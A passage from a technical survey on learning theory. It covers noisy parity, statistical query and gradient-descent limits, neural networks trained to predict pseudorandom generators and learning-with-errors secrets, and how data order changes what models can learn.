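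Oliveira and Santhanam (2016), in *Conspiracies between Learning Algorithms, Circuit Lower Bounds and Pseudorandomness*, extended the connection to an equivalence. For many standard classes of circuits, the following are either all possible or all impossible:

- learning the class in subexponential time by looking up values of the function
- compressing the complete table of any function in the class into a much smaller circuit
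- distinguishing these tables from random ones in time exponential in the number of input bits, which is polynomial in the size of the table.

So a learner that looks up only some of the values can in principle do as well as an algorithm that reads the whole table. Oliveira and Santhanam also proved that, if both sides may use a different circuit for each input length, each such class either contains a pseudorandom function secure against subexponential attacks or is learnable in subexponential time. For unrestricted circuits, neither the learner nor the test can exist if secure pseudorandom functions exist.

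Carmosino and colleagues' learner outputs a rule that contains a test of compressibility, some random bits and tables of stored answers. The method works because f has a small circuit, but the learner never searches for that circuit, and the rule can be accurate without resembling the circuit. Likewise, the interval rebuilt from two examples almost always differs from the true one, although the error is small. Successful compression guarantees accurate predictions on new data from the same distribution, but it doesn't guarantee that the learner has recovered the program that generated the data.

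## Parity functions and the limits of gradient training

A parity function outputs 1 if the number of ones in a hidden subset of the input bits is odd, and 0 otherwise. A textbook algorithm can learn the function from slightly more examples than there are input bits, but neural networks trained by gradient descent often fail to learn it with only 30 bits. Parity functions with correctly labeled examples are hard only for certain kinds of learner, unlike cryptographic rules, which are hard for every efficient learner.

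### Solving a parity by linear algebra

Suppose there are four input bits. Let h1 to h4 be 1 for the bits in the hidden subset and 0 for the others. Each example then gives an equation modulo 2:

| Input | Label | Equation |
|---|---|---|
| 1100 | 1 | h1 + h2 = 1 |
| 0110 | 1 | h2 + h3 = 1 |
| 0011 | 0 | h3 + h4 = 0 |
| 0111 | 0 | h2 + h3 + h4 = 0 |

Adding the last two equations gives h2 = 0, because terms that appear twice cancel. The other equations then give h1 = 1, h3 = 1 and h4 = 1, so the label is the parity of bits 1, 3 and 4.

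This method, Gaussian elimination, works for any number of bits. With n + 10 random examples, it takes about n³ steps and identifies the subset with probability above 99.9%.

### Adding noise

Elimination fails if some labels are wrong, because it adds many equations together and their errors accumulate. If 10% of labels are wrong, the sum of 25 equations is right only 50.2% of the time. Another method is to pick n examples, solve them as if all their labels were right, and check the solution on other examples. At the same error rate, this works about once in 194 tries for 50 bits, but only about once in 6 × 10^45 tries for 1,000 bits.

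Roughly 2,000 noisy examples contain enough information to identify one subset of 1,000 bits, but nobody knows how to find that subset efficiently.

The best known general algorithm, which Blum, Kalai and Wasserman published in 2000, adds together far fewer equations. It divides the input bits into blocks and looks for pairs of examples that agree on the whole first block. Adding such a pair cancels that block. The algorithm then pairs up the sums to cancel the next block, and repeats this until each equation contains a single unknown. With about ½ log n blocks, each final equation combines only about √n examples. For 1,000 bits, that is about 32 examples, so with 10% of labels wrong, a final equation is right only about 50.04% of the time. The algorithm therefore takes a majority vote over tens of millions of final equations for each unknown. The main difficulty is finding the pairs. Each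 block is about 2n/log n bits long, so finding pairs that agree on one takes roughly 2^(2n/log n) examples, or about 2^200 for 1,000 bits. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes the running time as subexponential, but it is nearly exponential.

A sparse parity depends on only k of the n bits. Trying every subset of size k finds the right one in about n^k steps. *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* (Barak, Edelman and colleagues, 2022) reports that with even a little noise, researchers believe the exponent must grow in proportion to k. Several cryptographic schemes rely on this assumption.

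### Learning from averages

Michael Kearns introduced statistical query learners in 1993 to handle noisy labels. Such a learner chooses a function of the input and label, with values between −1 and 1, and receives the function's average over all examples, to within a tolerance τ. It never sees individual examples. Randomly flipped labels multiply every correlation with the label by the same factor (0.8 if 10% are flipped), so the learner can correct for them.

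This kind of learner can't use elimination, and Kearns proved that it can't learn parities efficiently by any other method. To see why, we can write bits and labels as +1 and −1 instead of 0 and 1, so that a parity is the product of the bits in its subset. For any two different parities, some bit belongs to only one of the subsets, and flipping that bit changes whether the parities agree. They therefore agree on exactly half of all inputs, which makes them uncorrelated.

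The answer to a query depends on the hidden parity only through its correlation with some function b(x), whose values also lie between −1 and 1. Since the parities are uncorrelated with each other, b's squared correlations with all of them sum to at most 1. At most 1/τ² parities can therefore have a correlation above τ with b. For every other parity, "no correlation" is an acceptable answer, so a query that gets this answer rules out at most 1/τ² candidates.

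If 3 of 50 bits are relevant, there are 19,600 possible subsets. About 15 examples contain enough information to choose among them, since 2^15 is 32,768. With 25 examples, the chance that any wrong subset fits all the labels is below 0.1%.

A statistical query learner with a tolerance of 0.1 excludes at most 100 candidates per query, so it may need about 196 queries. Estimating each average to within 0.1 takes about 100 examples. A tolerance of 0.01 excludes up to 10,000 candidates per query, but each average then takes about 10,000 examples. In both cases, the number of queries times the examples per query must be roughly 19,600 or more. If the subset can be any of the 2^100 subsets of 100 bits, a learner that averages over a million examples per query would still need about 10^24 queries.

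### How little the gradient depends on the target

Gradient descent trains a network by computing the gradient, which is how fast the loss changes with each weight, and moving the weights in the direction that lowers the loss. The gradient is an average over examples. In *Failures of Gradient-Based Deep Learning* (2017), Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and Shammah measured how much the gradient depends on the rule the network is supposed to learn.

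Let p(x) be the network's output and h(x) the correct label. For squared loss, h affects the gradient only through the average of h(x) times the derivatives of p(x) with respect to the weights. Each entry of that average is the correlation between h and a fixed function. If h is drawn at random from N uncorrelated candidates, the sum-of-squares argument gives

E‖gradient for h − average gradient over all candidates‖² ≤ G²/N,

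where G² is a bound on the average squared length of the derivatives. The same bound holds for common classification losses. It applies to any architecture, so adding layers or units doesn't help unless it makes G much larger.

With 19,600 candidates, the gradients for different targets typically differ from their average by at most G/140. A gradient computed from a single example can have a random error of about G, and averaging over 19,600 examples reduces this to about G/140. For a random parity on 100 bits, the difference between gradients and their average is at most about G/10^15, which is far too small for 32-bit arithmetic, with about seven digits of precision, to detect.

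Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues also trained networks on random parities of d bits. The networks had one hidden layer of 10d ReLU units, enough to represent any of these parities. As d grew, accuracy after a fixed number of steps fell, and at around 30 bits the networks did no better than guessing after any reasonable training time.

Parity can be hard for gradient training even without bad local minima, where training gets stuck although lower losses exist elsewhere. *Benign Loss Landscapes Can Coexist with Worst-Case Hardness* (2026) proves that certain tree-shaped networks have no such minima of minimum norm when they learn the parity of all n bits. But from one half-learned state, every path that lowers the loss has order at least n/2, which roughly means that the loss barely changes at first.

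### Experiments on sparse parities

If only a few bits are relevant, gradient descent can succeed. Barak and colleagues trained fifteen kinds of network on parities of 2, 3 or 4 bits out of 10, 20 or 30:

- networks with one hidden layer of 10, 100 or 1,000 units, using ReLU or polynomial activation functions
- networks built from a single neuron with a zigzag, sinusoidal or polynomial activation function, with and without a trainable output layer
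- a network that multiplies k weighted sums of the inputs.

The experiments used fresh random examples at every step, in batches of 1 to 1,024, with three loss functions and three ways of choosing the initial weights. For every combination, at least one of four learning rates led to perfect accuracy on 8,192 test examples within 100,000 steps in at least 5 of 25 runs. Small Transformers, the architecture behind most language models, also learned the parities, but only with batches of at least 16 examples and the Adam optimizer instead of plain gradient descent.

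The number of training steps grew roughly as n raised to a power proportional to k, close to the statistical query bound. For larger n, however, training slowed down more than this power law predicts. No part of the networks favoured sparse rules, and the same network with the same settings took longer to train when k was larger.

In most runs, the error stayed near 50% for a long time and then fell quickly. Training doesn't seem to find the right subset by random search, which would sometimes succeed almost immediately. That didn't happen in a million runs. The time to success depended mainly on the initial weights, not on which examples the network received. If each unit were searching separately, widening the network would also speed up learning in proportion, but it didn't, even with up to three million units.

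During the plateau, the weights on the relevant bits were in fact growing steadily. Consider a ReLU unit whose initial weights are all 1. It is active when at least half of the inputs are +1, and the gradient for the weight on bit i is, up to sign, the average of

(parity) × (bit i) × (1 if the unit is active, otherwise 0).

If bit i is relevant, it cancels out of the product and leaves a parity of k − 1 bits. If it is irrelevant, the product is a parity of k + 1 bits. A majority vote correlates more strongly with the smaller parity. With 51 inputs and 4 relevant bits, for example, the gradient's magnitude is about 0.0011 for relevant bits and 0.00007 for the rest. Each example contributes 0, 1 or −1, so detecting this difference takes millions of examples, but training accumulates the difference over many steps. Barak and colleagues call it a Fourier gap.

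For even k, they proved that a two-layer ReLU network with a particular initialization can learn the parity this way, using batches of about n^k examples. They also proved that the error of an idealized network trained in infinitely small steps stays above 49% for almost all of training, so a flat loss curve is weak evidence that a model has learned nothing.

The required number of examples can be somewhat below n^k because one gradient contains an average for every weight. *RL for Reasoning by Adaptively Revealing Rationales* (2025) reports a conjecture that ordinary fully connected networks need about n^(k−1) steps on fresh examples. According to *Sometimes less is more* (Paren, 2026), Kou and colleagues proved in 2024 that two-layer networks can match the statistical query bound if training uses only the sign of each gradient entry.

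Paren trained fully connected networks and Transformers on parities in which about half the bits were relevant. With a fixed number of training steps, Transformers sometimes did worse when they had more distinct examples. Their training accuracy was also low, so they were learning too slowly rather than overfitting. The effect weakened but didn't disappear when the number of steps grew with the dataset. The fully connected networks kept improving with more data. The Transformers had about 35 times as many parameters and used different learning rates, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of architecture.

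### Fixed parities and ordinary gradient descent

The bounds so far concern a target drawn at random from many candidates, so they don't explain why networks struggle with one fixed rule, such as the parity of all the input bits. Since no single rule is hard for every learner, any explanation must depend on the network and the training method. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues point out that a suitable LSTM, a network that reads its input one item at a time, can learn this parity.

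Shoshani and Shamir (2025) proved in *Hardness of Learning Fixed Parities with Neural Networks* that ReLU networks with one hidden layer can't learn any fixed parity of sufficiently many bits. They assumed random Gaussian initial weights and gradient descent with a little noise added at each step. Unless the number of steps or some other setting is exponentially large in the number of relevant bits, the loss stays exponentially close to that of a network that always outputs zero.

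The theorem's constants are large, so for a network with 3,000 inputs and 3,000 hidden units, trained for a million steps with noise of variance 1, it applies only to parities of more than about 2,200 bits. In experiments, gradient training fails to learn parities of a few dozen bits.

Barzilai and Shamir (2026), in *Limitations of SGD for Multi-Index Models Beyond Statistical Queries*, studied ordinary stochastic gradient descent, which has no added noise and updates the weights after each random example. Instead of a parity, the target was sin(u·x), where x is a vector of d Gaussian inputs and u is a hidden vector of length √d. On inputs of +1 and −1, such functions include the parities. The useful part of the gradient is so small compared with the randomness of individual examples that the weights move almost at random. A random direction in d dimensions is nearly perpendicular to u, so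 the network learns almost nothing about u. For large enough d, the loss of a two-layer network with a small learning rate almost certainly stays near its initial value for e^(d^(1/3)) steps. This is only about 22,000 steps for d = 1,000, but it eventually exceeds any power of d.

### What exact gradients make possible

The statistical query bound allows the error in each average to be whatever helps the learner least. In real training, the error comes from the particular examples in a batch and contains information about them. *On (not) learning the Möbius function* (2026) distinguishes gradient descent with added noise, which is a statistical query method, from stochastic gradient descent on one example at a time, which belongs to the wider class of methods that learn from individual examples.

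In 2020, Emmanuel Abbe and Colin Sandon designed networks in which stochastic gradient descent can imitate any efficient learning algorithm, including Gaussian elimination. The architecture and initial weights act as a computer, and each update stores the current example in the weights and carries out part of the program. In 2021, they and other colleagues showed that this ability depends on the precision of the gradients relative to the batch size. In a batch of B examples, one example changes the average gradient by about 1/B. If rounding hides changes of that size, gradient descent can do no more than a statistical query learner.

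So gradient descent can learn a large parity, but the networks that do so this way are highly artificial. *Provable limitations of deep learning* (2018) proves that parities are still hard if the initial weights are random and training adds small perturbations. Ordinary networks also don't seem to use elimination. Barak and colleagues found that a network with 100 hidden units could learn a parity of 3 bits out of 50 even when 49% of the labels were wrong, a level of noise that would make elimination useless.

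The statistical query model can also make other problems look harder than they are. Barzilai and Shamir list several, including estimating the mean of a random matrix. The parity bounds also assume that inputs are uniformly random and that labels give only the final answer. Other input distributions, or data that show intermediate steps, can make parities much easier to learn.

### Noisy parity in a sequence

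A noisy parity can also be hidden in a stream of symbols. A hidden Markov model is a machine with a limited number of internal states. At each step, it moves to a random next state and outputs a symbol, with probabilities that depend only on its current state. Elchanan Mossel and Sébastien Roch showed in 2005 that learning these models in general is at least as hard as learning noisy parities.

Suppose a machine outputs 1,000 coin flips and then the parity of a hidden subset of them, which it gets wrong 10% of the time. It then repeats this with new coin flips and the same subset. The machine only has to track its position, its latest output bit and the parity so far, so about 4,000 states are enough.

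A predictor that knows the subset can keep track of the same things and easily reaches the minimum loss. The subset acts as a fixed seed, so there is no computational gap, but a learner has to find the subset from noisy examples. The Goldreich–Levin procedure would recover the subset from a predictor that guessed the last symbol of each block even slightly better than chance.

Failing to learn the subset barely raises the average loss. A predictor that uses the correct subset has a loss of about 1,000.47 bits per block of 1,001 symbols, and one that treats every symbol as a coin flip has a loss of 1,001 bits. The difference is about 0.0005 bits per symbol.

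Mossel and Roch also found an efficient learner for hidden Markov models whose transition matrices are far from singular, which excludes machines like this one. Vatsal Sharan, Sham Kakade, Percy Liang and Gregory Valiant later showed that a predictor can achieve an average divergence of ε per symbol on any hidden Markov model with n states by using a table of which symbols follow each window of about (log n)/ε symbols. With an alphabet of d symbols, estimating the table takes roughly d^((log n)/ε) symbols of data. They gave evidence that no efficient method needs much less data, assuming that certain random constraint problems are hard to refute. For small alphabets, they derived a similar limit from the hardness of noisy parity.

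## Neural networks trained on random number generators and ciphers

Most software doesn't need secure random numbers, so it uses fast but weak generators. These generators are short, public programs, so researchers can train a network on a generator's output and then look inside the network for traces of the program. Researchers have also trained networks on the learning with errors problem, which new encryption standards rely on.

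### Linear congruential generators

A linear congruential generator computes each number from the one before it:

x_(t+1) = (a·x_t + c) mod m

With m = 16, a = 5, c = 3 and a seed of 1, the first four steps give 8, 11, 10 and 5. The full cycle is

1, 8, 11, 10, 5, 12, 15, 14, 9, 0, 3, 2, 13, 4, 7, 6.

The cycle has 16 numbers, but the low bits repeat sooner. Odd and even numbers alternate, and the last two bits repeat every four steps. Each number is 4 more than the number four places earlier, mod 16. Whenever m is a power of 2 and the generator produces every number from 0 to m − 1, the k-th lowest bit repeats every 2^k steps.

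In *(How) Can Transformers Predict Pseudo-Random Numbers?*, Tao, Doshi and colleagues (2025) trained Transformers to predict the next number in such sequences. Each sequence had its own seed, a and c. The test sequences used values of a and c that never occurred in training, so the network couldn't rely on memorized values.

For a modulus of m = 2,048, one layer with a single attention head was enough. (An attention head is a component that selects earlier positions and passes on information from them.) For m = 2^32, only one of five training runs of a two-layer network reached and sustained 100% accuracy in predicting later numbers. The number of terms a network had to read before it could predict the rest grew roughly as the fourth root of m. When the modulus also varied between sequences, the network needed at least three layers, and it could predict sequences with new moduli of up to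 2^16.

The one-layer network received each number as an arbitrary symbol but learned similar internal representations for numbers with the same low bits. To predict a number, its attention head gives most weight to the number 2^k places earlier, with k as large as the sequence allows. The two numbers share their lowest k bits, so the network can copy those bits. In the cycle above, it could copy the last two bits of the number four places back. It computes the higher bits from numbers at several other distances. Accuracy therefore jumps each time the sequence length reaches a power of two. When Tao and colleagues blocked every position except the one with the most weight, the network still copied the low bits but could no longer predict the high ones.

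When the modulus varies, different heads sort numbers by their remainders after division by different primes. For m = 2,352, which is 2^4 × 3 × 7^2, removing one head destroyed the network's predictions of the base-7 digits, while its predictions of the base-2 and base-3 digits stayed above chance. Another head puts most weight on the largest numbers so far, which gives an estimate of the modulus. Tao and colleagues ran the network on a sequence with modulus 2,048 but replaced this head's output with its output for modulus 1,024. The network then often predicted numbers below 1,024. How the network computes the higher digits for a new modulus remains unclear.

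### Permuted congruential generators

NumPy, a widely used Python library, generates random numbers with a permuted congruential generator by default. This generator updates a hidden state by the same recurrence but outputs only a scrambled part of it. One version combines the two halves of the state with XOR, which gives 1 where two bits differ and 0 where they agree. It then uses the top bits of the state to decide how far to rotate the result. For the 8-bit state 10110110, the XOR of 1011 and 0110 is 1101. The top two bits are 10, which is binary for 2, so the generator rotates 1101 two places to the right and outputs 0111.

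The output has half as many bits as the state. The scrambling hides the short cycles of the low bits, so every output bit takes m steps to repeat.

Even so, Tao and Barkeshli (2025) found in *Learning Pseudorandom Numbers with Transformers* that networks could predict several versions of this generator. With a 16-bit state, a network trained on one version almost always predicted the next number correctly after reading 128 numbers from a sequence with new values of a and c. In another test, the generator output only the top bit of each state, without scrambling, and the network still predicted the 256th bit correctly 95% of the time.

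For larger moduli, it helped to use a curriculum, which means training on an easier version of the task first or alongside the harder one. At m = 2^20, a network trained from scratch was still at about 4% accuracy after 75,000 steps. Starting from a network already trained on m = 2^18 avoided most of this delay. Longer training from scratch might also have worked, so the experiment doesn't show that a curriculum is necessary.

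The network's learned representations suit a generator that rotates its output. They vary mainly along two directions, which correspond to the number of zeros in an output and the number of separate runs of zeros. Rotation changes neither, if one treats the ends of the number as joined. For example, rotating 00010111 right by one place gives 10001011, and both have four zeros in two runs. The same grouping appeared at larger moduli, which may explain why a network trained on a small modulus is a good starting point for a larger one.

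The number of terms needed for 90% accuracy was about ½√m for moduli m from 2^14 to 2^22, which is 128 terms for 2^16 and 1,024 for 2^22. Extrapolating to 2^64, far outside the tested range, gives 2^31, or about two billion terms. The exponent of m depends on the definition of success. It was between about 0.33 and 0.5 when thresholds were set relative to random guessing.

For a k-bit state, √m is 2^(k/2), so the required context grows exponentially with the length of the state. This growth is a limit of the trained networks and doesn't show that the generator is secure. Tao and Barkeshli cite a 2020 attack that recovers the 128-bit state of NumPy's generator from 64 outputs, using at most about 20,000 hours of processor time. But the attack requires the multiplier a, which the networks weren't given.

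### The Mersenne Twister

The Mersenne Twister, which Python's standard library uses, stores 624 words of 32 bits. Each bit of a new word is the parity of two or three bits from earlier words. The generator then mixes the bits of the new word in a reversible way and outputs the result. Anyone with 624 consecutive outputs can undo the mixing and compute every later output.

Li and Zeng (2025), in *Transformers in Pseudo-Random Number Generation*, proved that a Transformer with 17 layers can simulate this generator if it writes out intermediate steps. They chose the weights by hand to carry out each operation, so the theorem shows that a suitable network exists, but not that training on the generator's outputs would find it.

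They also trained a network on outputs shortened to 8, 12 or 16 bits and reported nearly perfect accuracy on the training data. The datasets were tiny, so the network may have memorized them. Each number partly depends on the one 624 places earlier, but the 8-bit sequences contained only 256 numbers, too few to include both.

In a separate test of prediction, Li and Zeng report an accuracy of 70% to 80%, whereas random guessing on 8-bit numbers would be right only 0.4% of the time. But they give few details of the test and don't examine how the network made its predictions.

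A network given all 624 outputs would have to find the relevant bits among 19,968. There are about 1.3 trillion possible parities of just three of these bits. *Software Platform for Hybrid Pseudo-Random Sequence Generation and Predictability Analysis* (2026) avoids this search by giving a network only the three earlier words that matter, and acknowledges that the network is then just fitting a known function.

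### Learning with errors

Learning with errors is the problem of finding a secret vector s of n integers from noisy equations. Each example consists of a random vector a and the label

b = a·s + e mod q,

where e is a small random error. In the earlier Learning with Rounding example, the inner product was 9 mod 16. With an error of 1, the label here would be 10. When q is 2, this is the noisy parity problem.

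The secret s acts as a fixed seed. *Salsa Fresca* (2024) explains that neural network attacks rely on the idea that a model must have learned s to predict b from a. If the secret consists of zeros and ones, an attacker can then extract it by adding q/2 to one coordinate of a at a time. The prediction should shift by q/2 if the secret has a 1 there, and stay about the same if it has a 0. The Goldreich–Levin procedure recovers a hidden string from a predictor in much the same way.

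*SALSA* (2022) introduced this attack on small secrets. *Improving ML Attacks on LWE with Data Repetition and Stepwise Regression* (Alfarano, Saxena and colleagues, 2026) reports that SALSA worked in up to 128 dimensions, on secrets that were all zeros except for three ones. There are only 341,376 such secrets in 128 dimensions, so trying them all would also have worked.

Later versions use lattice reduction, a standard technique that combines examples to make most coordinates of a small, although it also increases the noise. Smaller coordinates help because networks learn the task most easily when a·s rarely exceeds the modulus. The label is then almost a linear function of a, so the problem resembles ordinary regression. More non-zero entries in the secret make a·s larger, and a small modulus makes lattice reduction less effective.

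Alfarano and colleagues trained Transformers on such data and recovered denser secrets than earlier attacks of this kind. The table compares their results for secrets made of zeros and ones with ML-KEM-768, a version of a new encryption standard. *Prepping for post-quantum* (Patton and Schwabe, 2025) uses ML-KEM-768 as an example of key exchange on the web.

| Problem | Dimension | Modulus | Non-zero entries in the secret |
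|---|---|---|---|
| Recovered by a network | 256 | about 2^12 | up to 14 |
| Recovered by a network | 256 | about 2^20 | up to 70 |
| Recovered by a network | 512 | about 2^28 | up to 12 |
| Recovered by a network | 512 | about 2^41 | up to 75 |
| ML-KEM-768 | 768 | 3,329 (about 2^12) | about 480 on average |

Results were similar for secrets that also contained −1. Secrets in ML-KEM-768 have entries from −2 to 2, most of them nonzero. The networks recovered only very sparse secrets, even with a third as many dimensions as ML-KEM-768 and a modulus of similar size. Lattice reduction for these experiments took about 42 million hours of processor time.

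### Assumptions weakened in 2026

AI systems have also found weaknesses in cryptography by working on the mathematics rather than by training on a cipher's output. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), published in July, described new attacks on HAWK, a proposed lattice-based signature scheme, and on a simplified version of the AES cipher. Neither attack affected systems in use. The HAWK attack reduced the estimated work of breaking the scheme's smallest version from 2^64 to 2^38, but The Hacker News (2026) notes that it still takes exponential time.

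In October, OpenAI announced a proof that the Exponential Time Hypothesis is false. The hypothesis holds that solving 3-SAT takes time exponential in the number of variables. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Models Produce Breakthrough Mathematical Proofs and Results* reports that OpenAI had verified the proof in Lean, a computer proof checker. Tamindir's *Yapay Zekanın 27 Yıllık Bilgisayar Bilimi Hipotezini Çürüttüğü İddia Edildi* (2026) adds that Anthropic published its own proof within hours, and that neither algorithm is useful in practice. Even if the hypothesis is false, 3-SAT may still have no polynomial-time algorithm, and one-way functions may exist. The hardness of learning DNF formulas rests on an assumption about random K-SAT formulas, which also survives because it only rules out polynomial-time refutation.

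ML-KEM uses a structured version of learning with errors, in which the random vectors follow a regular pattern that makes keys shorter. The designers of Kyber, the scheme that became ML-KEM, had said that the best known attacks did not use this structure (quoted in The cr.yp.to blog, 2026). In November, Anthropic published a quantum algorithm, found by an unreleased Claude model, that solves some structured versions in quasi-polynomial time.

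This speed-up appears only at enormous sizes. According to IT-Administrator's *Anthropic rüttelt an Post-Quanten-Kryptografie* (2026), a group of independent cryptographers concluded that even 2^1000 quantum operations wouldn't be nearly enough to break the smallest version of ML-KEM. The attack gains its advantage as the blocks of structure get larger, but stronger versions of ML-KEM use more blocks and keep each one at size 256.

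Anthropic said that the result lowers its long-term confidence in structured lattices, while three companion papers raise its confidence in unstructured ones (quoted in ETV Bharat, *Anthropic Says It Found A Theoretical Way To Crack Encryption*, 2026). Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist at the University of Texas, was more worried, and told NPR that cryptography was in a period of "enormous volatility" (*Anthropic has found a theoretical way to crack advanced encryption*, 2026). The attack doesn't affect Chen and colleagues' result on networks with two hidden layers, which assumes that an unstructured problem is hard for ordinary computers.

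### What the networks recovered

The generators that these networks learned to predict are not secure. If m is a known power of 2, three consecutive numbers from a full-cycle linear congruential generator are enough to find a and c. In the example with m = 16, the numbers 1, 8 and 11 have differences of 7 and 3. Each step multiplies the difference by a, so 7a = 3 mod 16, which gives a = 5. Then c = 8 − 5 × 1 = 3. Success on such generators is not evidence that networks could predict a secure one. Tao and Barkeshli leave that question to future work.

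Networks that reached low loss on linear congruential generators had learned a mechanism that uses real structure in the generator. The mechanism found in the one-layer network relies on the repetition of the low bits instead of solving for a and c and then running the recurrence, and it needs many more terms than the algebraic method. The successful attacks on learning with errors recovered the secret itself. The evidence for permuted generators is less complete, because Tao and Barkeshli identified useful representations but not the full procedure the network uses to make its predictions.

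## How the order of data and visible intermediate steps change what is learnable

Reordering the same results, or writing out the intermediate steps of the computation, can turn an infeasible prediction problem into an easy one, so how hard data are to predict depends on more than the program that produced them.

For a predictor with unlimited time, order makes no difference. For any two variables X and Y,

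H(X) + H(Y|X) = H(X, Y) = H(Y) + H(X|Y).

The left side is the lowest total loss for a predictor that reads X first, and the right side is the lowest for one that reads Y first. An efficient predictor may reach this total in only one of the two orders. The earlier file of a million generator bits followed by their 128-bit seed is an extreme case. Moving the seed to the front cuts an efficient predictor's loss from about a million bits to 128, because the predictor can then run the generator.

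### Two primes and their product

Multiplication is easier to learn than factoring, even with small numbers. In *Arrows of Time for Large Language Models*, Papadopoulos, Wenger and Hongler (2024) trained a Transformer on strings of two primes below 100,000, the smaller one first, followed by their product. They trained an identical network on the same strings in reverse, so it had to predict the product, then the larger prime, then the smaller. There are about 46 million such pairs, so the entropy is 25.5 bits in either order. The table gives the losses in bits.

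| Part of the string | Entropy, primes first | Loss, primes first | Entropy, product first | Loss, product first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller prime | 13.0 | 13.0 | 0 | 0.03 |
| Larger prime | 12.5 | 12.5 | 0 | 12.1 |
| Product | 0 | 6.6 | 25.5 | 31.1 |
| Total | 25.5 | 32.0 | 25.5 | 43.3 |

The forward network learned which numbers are prime and, though imperfectly, how to multiply them. The backward network couldn't tell which ten-digit numbers are products of two such primes, and it got less than one bit of information about the larger prime from the product. It found the smaller prime almost without error when given both the product and the larger prime.

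Numbers this small are easy to factor, since a program can try all 9,592 primes below 100,000 in a fraction of a second. The dataset also contained 100 million strings, more than twice the number of possible pairs. The gap therefore reflects the limits of this network and its training. With primes of several hundred digits, no efficient predictor could close the gap if factoring is hard.

### One-way permutations

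Finzi and colleagues prove that such a gap exists for every one-way permutation f. Let X be n coin flips and let Y = f(X). Because f is a permutation, Y is also uniformly random, so the loss on whichever comes first is n bits. If X comes first, an efficient predictor can compute Y from it, so the loss on Y is at most a constant.

If Y comes first, let φ(Y) be the probability that an efficient model gives to the correct X. Drawing one sample from the model inverts f with an average probability of E[φ(Y)], which must be negligible because f is one-way. The logarithm is concave, so the loss on X satisfies

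E[log 1/φ(Y)] ≥ log 1/E[φ(Y)].

The right side, and therefore the gap between the two orders, eventually exceeds c log n for every constant c. This guarantee is small compared with n bits, but stronger assumptions give larger gaps. For example, if no feasible algorithm inverts f with probability above 2^(−100), the same inequality gives a loss of at least 100 bits on X.

Finzi and colleagues also show that if an efficient model can predict in both directions and fits the forward direction well, its predictions must violate Bayes' theorem. For some pairs, predicting X and then Y gives a larger joint probability than predicting Y and then X, by a factor that grows faster than any fixed power of n.

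### Rule 30 and chess

For an experiment, Finzi and colleagues needed a function that a Transformer can compute but may not be able to invert. They chose Rule 30, a cellular automaton. It consists of a row of cells, each 0 or 1, that all change at once. A cell's new value is

left XOR (centre OR right),

where left, centre and right are the old values of its left neighbour, the cell itself and its right neighbour. If the ends of the row are joined to form a ring, 00111000 becomes 01100100.

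The networks learned to predict pairs of rows eight steps apart. The loss reached the Shannon entropy when the earlier row came first but stayed above it when the later row came first, and the gap persisted with longer rows.

Eight steps of Rule 30 are easy to undo when the whole row is visible, although Finzi and colleagues describe the rule as believed to be one-way. Together with the new row, two neighbouring cells of the old row determine the cell to their left, because left = new centre XOR (centre OR right). An algorithm can therefore guess two cells, work leftwards around the ring, and check that the result agrees with the guess. For 01100100, three of the four guesses for the last two cells fail, and the fourth gives 00111000. Each row has at most four predecessors, so undoing eight steps means following at most 4^8 = 65,536 rows, however long the rows are. Since an efficient predictor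 could do this, the experiment shows only a limit of the trained networks.

The chess experiment used games from the website Lichess. One version of each game listed the moves and then the final position, and the other gave the final position first. Working out the position from the moves only requires updating the board after each move, but inferring the moves from the position is much harder. As expected, the position-first order gave a higher loss. It also gave a higher epiplexity, which suggests that the networks learned more structure from it. Both differences disappeared at small compute budgets, where the networks probably learned only surface patterns.

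Finzi and colleagues then took a 10-million-parameter network trained on each order and fine-tuned it on 50,000 examples of two new tasks. The two networks did equally well on chess puzzles, but the one trained on position-first games was much better at judging which side was ahead and by how much. Part of this advantage may come from the format, since the evaluation task shows a position followed by a label, much like the position-first games, whereas the puzzles consist of move sequences.

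### Forward and backward text

In 1951, Claude Shannon compared how well people predict text forwards and backwards. According to Papadopoulos and colleagues, he found predicting backwards "subjectively much more difficult", although the scores were only slightly worse. Papadopoulos and colleagues repeated the comparison with pairs of language models trained from scratch on the same web text with the same settings, one to predict the next token and the other the previous one.

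After training on about 27 billion tokens, Transformers with 405 million parameters had a loss of 4.155 bits per token when predicting English text forwards and 4.187 when predicting it backwards. In French, the losses were 4.022 and 4.129. The table shows how much higher the backward loss was for networks of different sizes.

| Parameters | French | English |
|---|---|---|
| 4.9 million | +0.15% | −0.33% |
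| 22 million | +1.49% | +0.11% |
| 162 million | +2.07% | +0.49% |
| 405 million | +2.65% | +0.76% |

The forward model also predicted better in nine other languages, including Arabic, Finnish, Vietnamese and Tagalog. In the four of these nine languages that have results at 1.6 billion parameters, the gap was larger than at 405 million. The gap also grew as the context increased from 16 to 512 tokens, which suggests that it depends on long-range structure.

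The effect is small but larger than the variation between training runs. Four repetitions in Greek gave a gap of 2.46%, plus or minus 0.18 percentage points. Papadopoulos and colleagues had built the tokenizer from forward text, which might have favoured the forward model, but rebuilding it from reversed text made almost no difference. In French, the gap is nearly two fifths of the improvement from increasing the network from 162 to 405 million parameters, and in English it is about a ninth.

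Other comparisons are less careful. *LEDOM* (2025) found that a backward model learned more slowly and ended with a higher loss. It attributes this to a higher average entropy per token backwards, but that can't be right, because the token entropies add up to the same total in both directions. *Reverse Modeling in Large Language Models* (2024) also found a higher backward loss, but in networks already trained on forward text. *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* (2024) reports that reversed text is about equally hard to predict, which is compatible with a gap of one or two percent.

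*Reversal Invariance* (Sahasrabudhe, 2025) argues that the training objective does not depend on direction, so forward and backward models should have indistinguishable learning curves. The minimum loss is the same in both directions. But the proof reverses both the text and the mask that determines which tokens the network can read, so the network still predicts each word from the words that came before it in the original text. This only relabels the positions, and the proof does not apply to a network that must predict earlier words from later ones. Sahasrabudhe did no experiments, but cites the networks that *Reverse Modeling* trained from scratch as matching forward ones.

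### Why backward text might be harder

Papadopoulos and colleagues propose an explanation based on sparsity. Suppose a sentence consists of four bits x1 to x4 followed by four bits computed from them modulo 2:

y1 = x1, y2 = x1 + x2, y3 = x2 + x3, y4 = x3 + x4.

Each y depends on at most two of the x's. Read backwards, the sentence begins with the y's, and the first x to predict is

x4 = y1 + y2 + y3 + y4,

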